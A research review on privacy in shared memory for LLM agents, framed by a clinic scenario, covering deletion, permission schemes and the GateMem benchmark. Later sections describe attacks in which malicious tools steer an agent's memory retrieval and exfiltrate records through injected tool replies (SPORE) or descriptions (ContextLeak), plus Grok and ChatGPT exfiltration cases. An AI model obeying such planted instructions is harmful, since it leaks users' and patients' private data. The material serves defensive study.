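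These links work well in tests when they are complete. Saleh and colleagues recovered no secrets after they removed or rebuilt every summary linked to a deleted source, but their benchmark recorded every link by design. *Ask, Forget, Repair* tested withdrawing information that an attacker had planted. When sources were not recorded, 67% to 93% of the saved items remained, depending on the model, compared with none when sources were recorded.

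Ding and colleagues point out that systems which summarise without recording their sources lack the information needed for such a repair. Early deletion can cause a similar problem. If the clinic deletes raw conversations after a week but keeps the summaries for a year, the agent can no longer rebuild a summary when Rao asks it to forget Hale. It has to delete the whole summary or edit the text, which risks missing a reference. Summaries should therefore expire no later than the conversations behind them, unless the clinic is prepared to lose entire summaries.

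Ameur and colleagues use encryption to make deletion reach every copy, including backups. Their system, LinEra, encrypts each message and each note the agent writes. The key for a note depends on the keys of everything the model read when it wrote the note:

$$k_{\text{note}}=H(k_1,k_2,\ldots,k_m,r).$$

Here $k_1$ to $k_m$ are the keys of the items the model read, $r$ is a secret value for the note itself, and $H$ is a function that nobody can compute without all of its inputs. To forget a message, the system destroys its ability to produce that message's key. It then cannot compute the key of any note based on the message, so every copy of those notes becomes unreadable.

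The researchers tested LinEra with 71 secrets, against an attacker who held every file and the system's current keys. After ordinary deletion, the attacker recovered 70 secrets. Giving each record its own key reduced this only to 67, because the model had copied most of the secrets into its notes. With LinEra, the attacker recovered none. LinEra cannot help if another message repeats the secret, or if someone copied the data out of the system before the deletion.

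A drawback is that deletion also destroys notes unrelated to the secret. If users delete a random share $p$ of their messages, a note based on $f$ messages survives with a probability of about $(1-p)^f$. With $p$ at 1%, a note based on four messages has a 96% chance of surviving, while one based on 180 has a 16% chance. When users deleted 1% of messages in the experiment, an agent that summarised whole sessions lost 73.0% of its notes, and one that took notes on four messages at a time lost 3.8%.

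For the agent that summarised whole sessions, these losses halved the score for answering questions from memory, from 27.8 to 13.8. Rewriting the lost notes from the remaining messages took 19 minutes and restored the score to 27.9. The score of the agent with shorter notes fell only from 31.8 to 30.7, without any rewriting. But its notes repeated secrets word for word more often, which makes complete deletion even more important.

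The researchers also tried linking each note only to the three items closest to it in meaning. This kept more notes, but with whole-session summaries the attacker could still learn what 13 of the 71 secrets were about. All these tests used models of at most 7 billion parameters, and stronger models might copy secrets more often or less often.

### Logs and legal duties

Some records must be kept after the task ends. Article 17 of the General Data Protection Regulation, the European Union's main privacy law, gives people a right to have their personal data erased "without undue delay", but it exempts data that an organisation is legally required to keep or needs for a legal claim. If national law requires a clinic to keep patient charts for a set number of years, Hale cannot have his chart erased during that time.

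The clinic can usually delete the agent's spreadsheet of Hale's results without losing anything it has to keep, because the spreadsheet only duplicates the chart. It has more reason to keep a log of the agent's actions, which investigators would need to trace a leak. *Graph-Based Personalized Memory for LLM Agents* describes a system called Kumiho that keeps every old version of a memory for auditing. Ordinary searches leave out the outdated versions, but an explicit request can still retrieve them. If the clinic's agent could make such a request, an attacker might persuade it to retrieve those versions.

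The clinic could instead keep the log where the agent has no access and record identifiers in place of the text. Marsh could then not use the agent to extract anything from the log, but an administrator or a thief might still read it. Even an entry showing only that the agent opened an HIV test in Hale's chart would reveal that he had taken one.

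## The case for shared memory with permissions

Separate stores and early deletion protect people by stopping the agent from carrying what it learns from one person to another. Supporters of shared memory argue that hospitals, teams and households often want an agent because it remembers across people. When Lind covers for Rao, he needs to know that she lowered Hale's dose and why. If that record is in Rao's private store, or the agent deleted it on Monday evening, Lind has to work this out himself, perhaps after prescribing the old dose. A babysitter who asks a family's assistant what to cook needs to know about the child's nut allergy, which a parent mentioned weeks ago.

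On this view, designers should control shared memory with permissions instead of eliminating it. *GATEMEM* (2026), a benchmark for shared assistants, gives the example of a relative who is allowed to know when a patient's appointment is but not the lab results. The agent has to store both facts, and what it should disclose depends on who is asking.

Gao and Zhang (2024), in *INMS*, proposed an early version of shared memory in which agents contribute to one pool of conversations. The survey *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026) found that multi-agent frameworks still tended either to share everything, which exposed private information, or to give each agent its own store, which stopped knowledge from spreading. The survey recommends role-based permissions, so that a project manager's agent could read summaries of a developer's work but not the code itself.

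*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) studies a related question and gives some support to having one agent for everybody. It compared a single agent serving a whole group with a team in which each person had their own agent. In one setting, urgent patients called a fully booked clinic, and the agents had to book each patient before a deadline and find a new time for whoever lost a slot. When details of a case arrived over several calls, the single agent succeeded in 84.6% of cases with Claude Opus 5, and the team in 70.2%. With GPT-5.6 Sol, the figures were 92.6% and 56.9%.

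Better instructions raised the Opus 5 team's score across all the clinic scenarios from 70.5% to 95.3%, above the single agent's 84.3%. However, the experiment measured performance, not memory leaks. The clinic's separate agents also shared patient notes, so the comparison provides little evidence about separate memories.

### Collaborative Memory

*Collaborative Memory* (Rezazadeh, Li and colleagues, 2025) proposes a design for groups whose members have different permissions, which may change. The design works in four steps.

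1. Set permissions. One graph links each user to the agents they may use, and another links each agent to the resources it may read, such as databases and documents. An administrator can add or remove links at any time.
2. Write. A write policy decides whether to keep a piece of information and where. The private tier holds records that only the originating user can see, and the shared tier holds records that others may be able to use. The policy can also change the text first, for example by removing Hale's name from a lesson about dose units.
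3. Record the origin. Each record permanently carries the names of the agents that contributed to it, the resources they read and the time.
4. Read. When someone makes a request, a read policy compares each record's origin with the permissions in force at that moment. It can return a record whole, return a reduced version or withhold it.

A simple form of the check in the last step has two conditions. If $A(m)$ and $R(m)$ are the agents and resources behind record $m$, user $u$ may read it at time $t$ only if

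$$A(m)\subseteq A_t(u)\quad\text{and}\quad R(m)\subseteq R_t(u),$$

where $A_t(u)$ is the set of agents the user may currently use and $R_t(u)$ is the set of resources those agents may currently read.

The graphs link people to agents, not directly to charts. To apply them to Lind's week of cover, suppose the clinic runs one chart agent for Rao's patients and another for Lind's. Both doctors can also use an agent that reads the drug guidelines. When Rao goes on leave, an administrator links Lind to Rao's chart agent. The agents save three shared records that week, and Rao returns the following Monday.

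| Shared record | Origin | Can Lind read it during the leave? | Can he read it afterwards? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hale's dose is lower because his kidneys are weaker | Rao's chart agent, Hale's chart | Yes | No |
| The guideline for the drug changed in March | Guideline agent, guideline | Yes | Yes |
| Hale's new dose fits the changed guideline | Both agents, both resources | Yes | No |

The administrator ends Lind's access by removing one link. Nobody has to search the memory for notes about Hale, and Rao can still read them all. Lind also loses the third record, because reading it requires access to both of its sources, just as combined data takes the strictest label in information flow control. If Lind covers for Rao again in the summer, restoring the link brings the records back. The same check has to cover Lind's private tier, or he could still read any notes on Hale that the agent saved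 there.

The design depends on a record of each memory's origin, which may be incomplete. Suppose Lind types a remark about Hale's kidneys from his own knowledge. The agent has read no chart, so the record lists none. If the write policy puts the remark in the shared tier, the check on resources won't stop anyone from reading it.

The check also has to run every time a program reads memory, and the fault in MemClaw showed that this is easy to get wrong. Neo4j's *Cross-agent memory sharing*, the documentation for a memory product, warns developers that not every method accepts or enforces a user identifier.

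Other designers limit what enters shared memory. *Shared Selective Persistent Memory for Agentic LLM Systems* (2026) describes workspaces that keep task settings, generated code and finished work but never conversations or logs of tool calls. Owners control the workspace, stewards can edit it, and viewers can ask questions and add their own data. Such a workspace would not keep a transcript of Rao's question about Hale, although it could keep a finished report on Hale.

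*Governed Collaborative Memory as Artificial Selection in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) argues that permissions also don't determine which memories should become lasting, shared knowledge. For example, Lind's agent might conclude from one case that a drug is safe for patients with weak kidneys. Even if every doctor were allowed to read that conclusion, the clinic would not want all its agents to act on it.

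### Letting a model choose the label

In a busy clinic, doctors are unlikely to label every record themselves. Johnson and colleagues' system, AIM, extracts facts from each message and uses a language model to label each one as public or private. The model is instructed to mark team meetings, deadlines and shared resources as public, and personal preferences, individual schedules and health or financial details as private.

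Once the model has chosen a label, ordinary software enforces it by filtering the search, so each user can retrieve only public records and their own private ones. When AIM checks for duplicates, it compares a new private record only with the same user's private records, because a message that the fact was already on file could reveal what someone else had said.

The researchers tested the labels on 672 simulated interactions involving 93 users, in coding, customer support, education and travel planning. GPT-5.4 did best, with 96.0% of labels correct on average, and Llama 3.3 70B did worst, with 89.5%. Even the best result means about one wrong label in 25. The score counts wrongly private and wrongly public labels equally, but their consequences are very different. Lind misses something useful if the model marks a public fact as private, but if it marks Hale's diagnosis as public, the database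 will return it to anyone whose request matches, even when the access control works as designed.

Two labels are also too few for a clinic. The model would probably mark Rao's note on Hale as private because it concerns health, so Lind could not read it while covering for Rao. If the note were public, Marsh could read it too. Collaborative Memory can give Lind access without giving it to Marsh, because its permissions depend on particular agents and resources. Johnson and colleagues suggest, as future work, limiting some public records to groups of users. They also acknowledge that any user can add a false public record, which makes memory poisoning easier.

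### What users gain from each other's experience

Sharing helps most when a user's own history contains nothing relevant. *Learning from Others, Acting for You* (Hu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) presents ShareMem, a system that shares methods but not preferences. A shared entry describes how to do a task and which preferences to look up, and the current user's private memory supplies the details. For example, the entry might say to check the doctor's preferred letter format before writing to an insurer. Rao's and Lind's agents would then each find their own doctor's format.

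The researchers compared ShareMem with the same system restricted to each user's own experience. They used four models: Qwen 3.6 27B, DeepSeek V4 Flash, Gemma 4 26B and Gemini 3 Flash.

| Benchmark | What it scores | Gain from sharing, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Mind2Web | Correct steps on recorded web pages | 2.4 to 4.1 |
| VitaBench 2.0 | Delivery, shopping and travel tasks completed | 1.3 to 2.5 |
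| MemoryCode | Code that follows the user's own rules | 0.2 to 2.9 |

Every model improved slightly on every benchmark. In a further test on Mind2Web with Qwen, the researchers kept the tasks the same and changed which users had past experience of each website. Sharing added 4.1 points when users had no experience of the site they were working on, 1.3 points when they had some for about half the tasks, and nothing when they had some for nearly all of them. A newly hired doctor would therefore benefit more than Rao, who has used the clinic's agent for years.

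The benefit of sharing memory also depends on the quality of the experiences shared. When the researchers replaced human demonstrations with the agent's own attempts, including failed ones, ShareMem's advantage over individual memory fell from 4.7 points to 0.3.

In another version, agents could also retrieve other users' preferences. The software labelled each preference with its owner, reserved at least seven of ten places for the current user's preferences when enough were available, and told the model to treat the others only as hints. On average, this version did worse than ShareMem with all four models on both benchmarks that involved preferences. With Gemma on MemoryCode, it scored 50.1, compared with 57.6 for ShareMem and 56.9 for an agent with the user's own preferences and no shared experience.

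To find out why, the researchers examined tasks that had failed after the agent saw other people's preferences. They counted a case as misuse only if the agent had used another person's preference, the current user's preferences did not support it, and using it had directly caused part of the failure. A model judged each suspected case three times, and all three judgements had to agree. This confirmed misuse in 3.5% of the 6,809 failures on VitaBench and 3.4% of the 4,904 on MemoryCode, where the rate varied from 0.3% with DeepSeek to 10.7% with Gemma. These rates cover only failed tasks and measure wrong choices rather than disclosure. They still show that labelling a record with its owner's name does not reliably stop a model from using it for someone else, as So and colleagues found with saved logins.

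### A test with planted private facts

ShareMem's tests did not measure whether private facts entered the shared store. Wang, Unal and colleagues (2026), in *Who Remembers What?*, did so with MIXUA, which gives each lesson one of four audiences: one user working with one agent, one user with any agent, any user of one agent, or everyone. A lesson $e$ may go only where it is both useful and safe to disclose:

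$$\mathrm{Aud}(e)\subseteq G(e)\cap D(e).$$

$G(e)$ is the set of user and agent pairs for which the lesson holds, and $D(e)$ is the set of pairs that can read the lesson without learning anything private about the user it came from.

After each task, a model splits the record of what happened into reusable and protected parts. Two separate writers then turn the parts into memory entries. The writer of shared entries never receives the protected part. The software stores entries from the protected part only in the original user's memory, whatever label the second writer gives them. A model still decides the initial split, so a private fact put in the reusable part by mistake could reach everyone.

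To test this, the researchers created five fictional users and planted their personal details in the folders where agents worked on coding and spreadsheet tasks. Each user had nine identifying details, such as a home address and a social security number, and facts in 14 other categories, such as health and religion. The researchers used real people's answers to a 2014 Pew Research Center survey to determine which of these facts counted as private for each user. The files had ordinary names such as "form.txt", and the agents' instructions did not mention that they were sensitive.

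Agents opened a planted file in 11% to 26% of attempts, depending on the version of MIXUA. The researchers checked each version's memory about 18,000 times for private facts stored where they should not be. They found none in three of the four versions and four in the other. Those four disappeared when the researchers added a periodic review of the whole store. In one attempt, an agent copied a name, birth date and address from a passport form into its working record. None of the planted details reached memory, but two lessons from the same attempt later helped other users.

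Preferences leaked more often. Between 0.9% and 4.8% of checks found one user's preference in memory that another could read.

Sharing also improved the agents' work. MIXUA's four versions raised the share of tasks passed by 13 to 16 percentage points compared with agents that had no memory. A single store for everyone raised it by 11.5 points, and a separate memory for each pair of user and agent raised it by 4.3. MIXUA also followed 80% to 90% of the preferences that users had stated earlier, compared with 11% for the single store. Its advantage over the single store may not hold in a large organisation. In one run with 100 users, MIXUA gained 5.8 points and the single store gained 7.3, a difference that could be due to chance.

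The low leak rate comes from a limited test. In most attempts the agent never opened a planted file, so it had nothing new to leak, and no hostile user tried to extract the facts. MIXUA also makes information visible either to one user or to everyone, so Rao, Lind and the clinic's pharmacist could not share notes on Hale without Marsh seeing them too. Wang and colleagues caution that their result does not justify deploying shared memory without access control and a privacy review.

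### GateMem

*GATEMEM* tests what happens when people with different permissions question an agent about a shared memory. It contains 91 simulated episodes set in medical practices, offices, education and households. Episodes average 13 participants and 223 turns, during which facts change, people gain or lose permissions, and some ask the agent to forget things.

At 2,218 checkpoints, the researchers ask the agent a question. They give it the asker's verified identity and the relevant access rules, but do not tell it what they are testing. At 728 checkpoints, the asker is entitled to a full, current answer. At 727, the agent should withhold some or all of the information. At the other 763, someone has already asked for the information to be deleted, and the agent should behave as though it doesn't remember it.

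The combined score is

$$\text{score}=U\,(1-A)\,(1-F),$$

where $U$ is the share of legitimate questions the agent answers properly, $A$ is the share of access tests it fails, and $F$ is the share of deletion tests it fails. Because the terms multiply, an agent cannot score well by answering everything or by refusing everything. The table gives the medical results with GPT-5.4, in percentages.

| Memory method | Useful answers | Access failures | Forgetting failures | Combined score |
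|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole history in the context window | 91.4 | 10.4 | 2.3 | 80.1 |
| Plain retrieval | 64.8 | 25.0 | 7.9 | 44.7 |
| Retrieval with access rules | 37.1 | 10.9 | 4.0 | 31.8 |
| A-Mem | 65.7 | 24.0 | 6.8 | 46.6 |
| Mem0 | 38.1 | 28.1 | 5.6 | 25.8 |
| ReMem-I | 56.7 | 28.6 | 9.0 | 36.8 |
| ReMem-S | 54.1 | 26.3 | 8.7 | 36.4 |

Adding access rules to retrieval more than halved the access failures, but it also removed so much useful information that the combined score fell. Giving the model the whole history worked best here and in most of the other tests, but it was far from safe. With the whole history, GPT-5.4 failed 33.9% of access tests in the office episodes. DeepSeek V4 Pro was more consistent, with combined scores between 67.9 and 71.0 in all four settings. Usefulness alone is a poor guide, as the results for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite show. It answered 88.3% of legitimate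 questions properly in the office episodes, but its combined score was 9.6 because it failed 69.0% of access tests and 64.9% of forgetting tests.

The whole-history method also benefits from short episodes. An average medical episode has about 205 turns of 16 tokens (words or parts of words), or roughly 3,400 tokens. A real clinic would produce far more, and would have to pay for the model to reread it all with every question.

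Some of the failures reveal no information. The agent has to classify each reply as an answer, a partial answer, a refusal or a statement that it has no memory, and it fails an access test if it chooses the wrong type. GPT-4o judged the replies, and on a sample its results were within about one percentage point of human reviewers'.

Other replies look safe but reveal protected information. In one medical test, a relative with no right to the information asked whether a chart was for the Ortega patient seen in dermatology or was the one about a sexually transmitted infection. The agent using A-Mem classified its reply as a partial answer with the protected details removed, yet the text linked the patient to the infection chart. The agent using Mem0 also marked its reply as redacted but confirmed dermatology. A clinic that counted refusals and redactions in its logs would record both replies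 as successes, because only their wording shows the leak.

Deleted information came back in a similar way, often when someone asked a yes-or-no question about it. With GPT-4o-mini, indirect questions, confusion between patients, and requests from clinicians not assigned to the case caused more access failures than blunt demands for protected data. Lind's request for Hale's chart after Rao's return would count as a request from an unassigned clinician.

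The benchmark did not test Collaborative Memory or AIM, so its failure rates do not apply directly to systems whose software withholds forbidden records from the model. Such a system could have kept the infection chart out of the context window if the chart's permissions were set correctly. It would have more trouble when a permitted record implies a forbidden one. For example, a relative who is allowed to know where Hale's next appointment is could infer Hale's HIV status if the appointment is at an HIV clinic.

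## Does separating users stop extraction?

The people in GateMem's episodes could ask an agent about one another because it kept a single memory for all of them. Gao and colleagues accept that separate stores would prevent this, but they consider it "dangerously premature" to conclude that the records are therefore safe. They developed an attack called SPORE to show why.

The disagreement arises from different assumptions about who the attacker is. Rao's own agent still has to read her records to help her, and it passes some of them to tools. Suppose a dishonest company runs the service that the clinic uses to book appointments. The company doesn't need an account on the clinic's agent. When Rao asks for a follow-up appointment for Hale, the company only has to get the agent to include more of Rao's records in the request than the booking requires.

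Lin and colleagues' retrieval condition doesn't prevent this, because the requester is Rao, who is allowed to read all of these records. The data leaves even though the login, the separate store and every ownership check work correctly.

### How a tool can search someone's memory

The attacker in the SPORE study is a developer who publishes a tool on an online marketplace, where an agent's builders find it and add it to the agent. The developer cannot see the agent's model, instructions or memory, but controls the tool's responses and can change them at any time. A clinic that tested the booking service before adding it might therefore find nothing wrong.

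A tool's reply can influence both what the agent retrieves and what it sends out. Many agents search long-term memory at every step, using the latest input as the search text. After a tool call, that input is the tool's reply, so the booking service's wording helps determine which of Rao's records enter the context window. The model also reads the reply and may follow instructions in it, as in any indirect prompt injection. If the instructions lead the agent to call the tool again and include the records it has just retrieved, the booking service receives them. It can then reply about another subject to obtain different records.

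Gao and colleagues first adapted three older attacks, including MEXTRA, by putting the search words and the instruction together in every reply. This worked poorly because the instruction is long and stays the same, so it dominates the search and keeps retrieving the same few records.

SPORE gets around this by using the session history, which keeps the instruction in the context window after the agent reads it. The tool's later replies can then contain only search words, so a reply about heart disease retrieves records about heart disease. SPORE bases each new subject on the records it has already received, much as RAG-Thief and IKEA do.

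The history also means that one exchange with the tool can have lasting effects. Normally the tool can act only when a user's request requires it, and the agent's limit on tool calls soon ends the exchange. But if the instruction is still in the history when Rao asks her next question, the agent may call the tool again, even if her question is unrelated to appointments. This can continue until the instruction drops out of the history or Rao starts a new session.

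If the agent saves the instruction to long-term memory, a new session doesn't remove it. Whenever Rao asks something that resembles the saved entry, the agent may retrieve it and start sending out her records again. Separating users doesn't prevent this, because the entry is in Rao's own store.

### What SPORE recovered

The researchers built agents with 200 records in long-term memory, using GPT-5-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and a DeepSeek chat model with three memory systems. LTMemory only searches for similar records. GAMemory also writes general conclusions about its stored records, and SCMemory decides whether to search and summarises long exchanges. In the standard setup, each search returned three records.

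They tested three levels of contact with the malicious tool:

- **Frequent contact.** The user made 200 requests that called the tool, to approximate an attacker with unlimited opportunities.
- **Occasional contact.** In the laboratory tests, up to 20 requests called the tool. After each one, the user asked unrelated questions in the same session.
- **A single contact.** One request called the tool, and the agent saved the instruction to long-term memory. The user then asked 200 everyday questions in new sessions.

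The researchers also attacked agents built on two commercial platforms, Dify and Coze, with Mem0 as the agents' memory. They ran their own copies and used no real users' data. The table shows the percentage of records recovered from a store of conversations between patients and doctors.

| Agent | Frequent contact | Occasional contact | Single contact |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini, LTMemory | 80.0 | 47.0 | 76.5 |
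| Gemini 2.5 Pro, LTMemory | 75.5 | 42.0 | 77.5 |
| DeepSeek, LTMemory | 69.0 | 30.0 | 75.0 |
| GPT-5-mini, GAMemory | 71.0 | 27.0 | 68.0 |
| GPT-5-mini, SCMemory | 55.0 | 30.5 | 69.5 |
| Dify, Mem0 | 53.0 | 46.5 | 34.0 |
| Coze, Mem0 | 60.5 | 67.5 | 29.5 |

With frequent contact, SPORE recovered 160 of the 200 records (80%) from the agent in the first row. The adapted version of RAG-Thief recovered 30.0% from the same agent, IKEA 12.5% and MEXTRA 3.0%. SPORE recovered 25.0% of the records when limited to five contacts within continuing sessions, and 14.0% when limited to one.

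A single contact that reached long-term memory recovered far more data than 20 contacts that relied on the session history. The saved instruction never expired, and the user's 200 later questions gave it many chances to take effect. But the researchers had tied the instruction to a routine topic, the user's plans for the previous week, and most of the tests used questions related to that topic. When the questions were least similar to the topic, the attack still recovered 42.0%.

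Rates on the commercial platforms were mostly lower than in the laboratory, where the researchers knew how the agent worked. The exception was Coze, at 67.5% in the test with occasional contact. Dify's rate in that test was close to the laboratory figure.

The amount recovered also depended on the memory's design and contents. With frequent contact, the recovery rate rose from about 60% when each search returned two records to 90.5% when it returned six. On a store of everyday conversations, SPORE recovered 57.5% from GPT-5-mini with LTMemory but 26.5% with SCMemory. Gao and colleagues think SCMemory leaked less because it filtered out some malicious searches.

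A user might notice a problem. In the frequent-contact test with GPT-5-mini, the agent properly answered only 61.5% of the user's requests. Rao would probably complain about an assistant that failed that often, though she might not suspect theft. In the single-contact test with Gemini 2.5 Pro, the agent properly answered 98.0%, so she would have little reason to complain.

These results apply to agents that search memory automatically. If an agent searched only when its user asked about earlier work, a tool's reply could not start a search, and the tool would have less control over what the agent retrieved. The three models are also much less capable than the best models of late 2026, which might resist these instructions more often.

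One malicious tool can attack every user whose agent calls it. If all the clinic's doctors book through the same malicious service, it can collect records from each doctor's store. Gao and colleagues point out that the tool may also learn which user each record came from. Many agents connect to tools through OAuth, a standard that lets a program act on a user's behalf, and the access token they present can identify the user, so the attacker could sort the stolen records by user.

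### Defences against SPORE

The researchers tested two defences in the frequent-contact condition. One was a warning in the agent's standing instructions not to transmit private data. The other was a second language model that checked each tool reply for hidden instructions before the agent acted on it.

| Defence | SPORE: records recovered | RAG-Thief: records recovered |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80.0% | 30.0% |
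| Checking tool replies | 54.0% | 10.0% |
| Warning in the standing instructions | 32.5% | 1.5% |

The warning almost stopped RAG-Thief, but SPORE still extracted nearly a third of the records. Gao and colleagues explain that they had searched for wording that gets past a model's safety training, and that any defence written in natural language is vulnerable to the same kind of search. The checking model may also have had less to detect, because most of SPORE's replies contain only search words. The researchers did not report testing the two defences together.

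They recommend that platforms separate tools as well as users. A platform would classify records by sensitivity and let each tool receive only the records it is authorised to have. If $\tau$ is the tool and $D(c)$ is the set of records whose contents go into a call $c$ to that tool, the rule can be written as

$$D(c)\subseteq\{m\in M_t : \tau\in\mathrm{scope}(m)\}.$$

This applies Lin and colleagues' condition to the tool instead of the person asking. A weather service would not be in the scope of any patient's record, so the platform would not send it Hale's record, whatever the service's replies contained.

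Gao and colleagues argue for this remedy but did not test it. They reason that hidden instructions could not defeat the limit because software outside the model would enforce it. That is a good argument for the check, but the software still has to work out what is in $D(c)$. A model can reword and combine records, so a call may contain Hale's diagnosis without repeating any sentence from his record. The software could assume that the call contains everything the model has read, as information flow control does, but it would then block many legitimate calls.

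When a tool's reply triggers retrieval, the platform could instead search only the records that the tool is allowed to receive. This would prevent SPORE from exploring the rest of the memory, but it would not protect a record already retrieved into the context window for Rao's own question.

Some tools also need sensitive information. The booking service needs Hale's name and perhaps the reason for his visit. If it had permission to see those details for every patient, a dishonest company could still collect them all. The clinic would have to limit the service to the patient in the current booking, which means separating tasks as well as tools.

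### Leaks through a tool's description

To choose between tools, the model reads the name and description of each one the agent has installed. *ContextLeak* (Jia, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows that this text can lead an agent to select a malicious tool and hand over its context in the first call, so the tool may not need to send a reply.

The attack presents the tool as a normal part of the agent's work, one that needs full information to give good results. The tool's code cannot read the agent's context, so the attack depends on the model supplying it. Restricting the tool's access to files therefore wouldn't help.

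The researchers trained a language model to write such names and descriptions, then tested them on 200 simulated users whose requests covered subjects such as medicine, travel and email. The agent ran on Qwen-3-8B, a small open model. The researchers measured how often the agent selected the malicious tool and how much information it then passed on.

| Information the attacker wanted | Malicious tool selected | What the agent passed on when it selected the tool |
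|---|---|---|
| The user's current request | 92% | Almost the exact text |
| The conversation history | 89% | Most of the text |
| The list of installed tools | 86% | 65% of the tool names, on average |

In the clinic, the conversation history could include Rao's question about Hale and the agent's answer. Even the list of tools might reveal what kind of medicine she practises.

Jia and colleagues trained the attack against Qwen-3-8B, but it also worked against other models. Agents running on GPT-4.1, GPT-5-mini and GPT-5.1 selected the malicious tool in 56% to 85% of cases, depending on the model and the target. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, selected it in 22 of 100 attacks when running on Claude Sonnet 4.6.

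The researchers suggest that more capable models may be easier to exploit because they follow tool descriptions more closely. The lower rate for Claude Code counts against this, although that test had 20 tools available, and in other tests the attack worked less well when there were more tools.

The researchers tested four detectors, including a scanner designed for agents' tools, on 200 malicious tools and 200 ordinary ones. The detectors missed 97% to 100% of the malicious tools and flagged no more than 2% of the ordinary ones. The malicious tools' descriptions contained no obvious attack, and ordinary tools often request background information too.

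Training the model to resist hidden instructions worked better in some cases. With two such methods, the model's rate of choosing the malicious tool fell to between 6% and 10%, but it also supplied worse inputs to legitimate tools. The test used Llama-3-8B, which chose the right tool only 18% of the time before that training, so the results provide little evidence about current models.

ContextLeak did not test extraction from long-term memory, but Jia and colleagues expect the attack to extend to it. A record the agent has already retrieved is part of the same context as the conversation. Unlike SPORE, the attack cannot steer the agent through the rest of the store. A separate store for Rao would prevent the tool from receiving Lind's records through Rao's session, but would not protect what Rao's agent had already read.

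### Leaks in commercial chatbots

Adversa AI's *Zero-click Grok data theft* (2026) describes a case from August 2026 in which an attacker could use text on a web page to take a user's data from Grok, xAI's widely used chatbot. The user only had to ask Grok to summarise the page. The page contained encrypted instructions that safety filters could not read but Grok could decrypt and follow.

Grok then sent the attacker the user's name, approximate location and subscription level, along with everything the user had typed in that conversation, without asking permission or showing a warning.

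The attack took data from the current conversation rather than from stored memory, and all of it belonged to the person using Grok, so separating users' memories would have made no difference. Starting a new conversation before opening the page would have left less data to steal, which supports separating tasks.

Adversa AI, which sells security software for agents, reported the problem to xAI on 3 June 2026. xAI acknowledged the report but gave no date for a fix, and it did not answer messages on 4 and 10 August. Adversa AI could still reproduce the attack on 19 August. Ars Technica's article *Grok exfiltrates user data when malicious instructions are encrypted* says Grok was still leaking data at publication. xAI does not appear to have announced a fix since.

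In 2024, Embrace The Red's *Security ProbLLMs in xAI's Grok* had already described how hidden instructions could make Grok send chat data to an outside server through the X app for iPhones. xAI at first replied that it could not reproduce the leak. SC Media's *New attack bypasses AI guardrails by encrypting malicious prompts* (2026) mentions a similar attack, from the same week as the more recent Grok disclosure, that made Microsoft 365 Copilot send out a password.

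In June 2026 OpenAI introduced Lockdown Mode, an optional ChatGPT setting that limits outgoing network requests to try to stop data from leaving. It doesn't depend on the model detecting an attack, but it works only if the software covers every route by which data could leave.

The security company Check Point found a gap in ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode. A flaw in the feature for previewing web pages inside a chat let content escape the restrictions and send out chat data, according to The Hacker News' *Researchers Bypass ChatGPT Lockdown Mode to Exfiltrate Chats Without User Interaction* (2026). OpenAI fixed the flaw on 18 September 2026. MemClaw's unchecked fetch route was a similar gap.

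### What separate stores guarantee

SPORE, ContextLeak and the Grok attack all take a person's data through that person's own agent. Separate stores therefore still prevent Marsh's requests from retrieving Rao's records, provided that every route into memory enforces the identity from the login.

Separate stores also limit how much an attacker can take through one person's session. Suppose a hospital has 50 doctors with 200 records each. A malicious tool that gained control of Rao's agent could search all 10,000 records in a shared memory with no access checks, but only her 200 if each doctor had a separate store. To reach Lind's records, the tool would need Lind's agent to call it or read its instructions. Separation could therefore prevent most of the damage from a rarely used tool, but a malicious booking service that every doctor uses could eventually reach all 50 stores.

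The guarantee doesn't cover what an agent does with records it is allowed to read. Rao's agent could send her entire store to an outside company without breaking any retrieval rule. To prevent that, the clinic has to control which tools the agent can call, what data each call may contain and what the agent may save from a tool's reply. If the agent could use only trusted tools inside the clinic and couldn't contact anyone outside, planted text could still mislead it but couldn't make it send Hale's records to a stranger. The agent also couldn't book appointments with outside services.

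Separation also doesn't stop users from misusing their own memory. *FragFuse* (Zixin Rao, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) found that an access rule that judges each request alone can miss a forbidden task when the agent's memory combines material from several acceptable requests, even if no other user shares that memory. This would not let Marsh search Rao's separate store, because the software would still look only in her own. It could matter if the clinic relied on a model to review her requests one at a time, for example to stop her from using a tool that only doctors may use.

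## Can a language model decide what may be shared?

A clinic that asked a model to review Marsh's requests would trust it with a decision that most of the designs so far give to ordinary software. Some designers do let a model decide. AIM uses one to label each record public or private, and MIXUA uses one to split an experience into a reusable part and a private part. Other designers, including Gao and colleagues, want code outside the model to decide.

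### Records that mix shareable and private facts

Suppose Marsh has to find a time for Hale's next check-up, and Rao's notes say that he can't come on Tuesday morning because he will be at the HIV clinic. Marsh needs to know that he is unavailable then, but has no right to know why. If a permission covers the whole note, granting it shows her the diagnosis, and refusing it lets her book a time Hale can't make. Information flow control has the same difficulty, because even "not Tuesday" would carry the note's label.

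The clinic could store Hale's availability and his reasons in separate fields and show Marsh only the first. That is probably the best solution for a task that comes up every day. But much of an agent's memory is free text, and nobody can define a field in advance for every fact that might need separating.

The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum set out the theory of contextual integrity in 2004. Under this theory, a flow of information is appropriate when it matches the norms of the setting in which people first shared the information (Gupta, Mohammadi Sepahvand and colleagues, *PiSAs*, 2026). A fixed rule doesn't account for the fact that the same information can be proper to pass on in one case and a violation in another, depending on who sends it, who receives it and whom it concerns. Rao may tell a specialist about Hale's diagnosis so that the specialist can treat him, but she may not tell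 Marsh, and the specialist may not tell Hale's employer.

On this view, whether a fact is private depends on the norms of the situation. A filter that blocked the word "HIV" would stop the referral to the specialist but allow a message naming the street where everyone knows the HIV clinic is. The norms are mostly unwritten, and the best argument for letting a language model judge is that it has learned at least something about them from its training text.

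The argument for using code to make this decision is that a model's answer can change with the wording of a request, including wording that an attacker chooses. SPORE got past a written warning this way, and some agents in GateMem gave away secrets when people asked indirectly. Code that checks Marsh's login gives the same answer however she phrases her request.

### How well models judge mixed records

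Gupta and colleagues tested models' judgement on 265 workplace scenarios in which a team of people shares one system of agents. They labelled every fact by whether it suits the task and who may know it. In one task, a coordinator decides whether a patient can leave hospital. The agent may need a physician's report that the patient is stable, a physiotherapist's report on walking and a social worker's confirmation of help at home. Every scenario can be solved without inappropriate information, and nobody in the scenarios is trying to steal anything.

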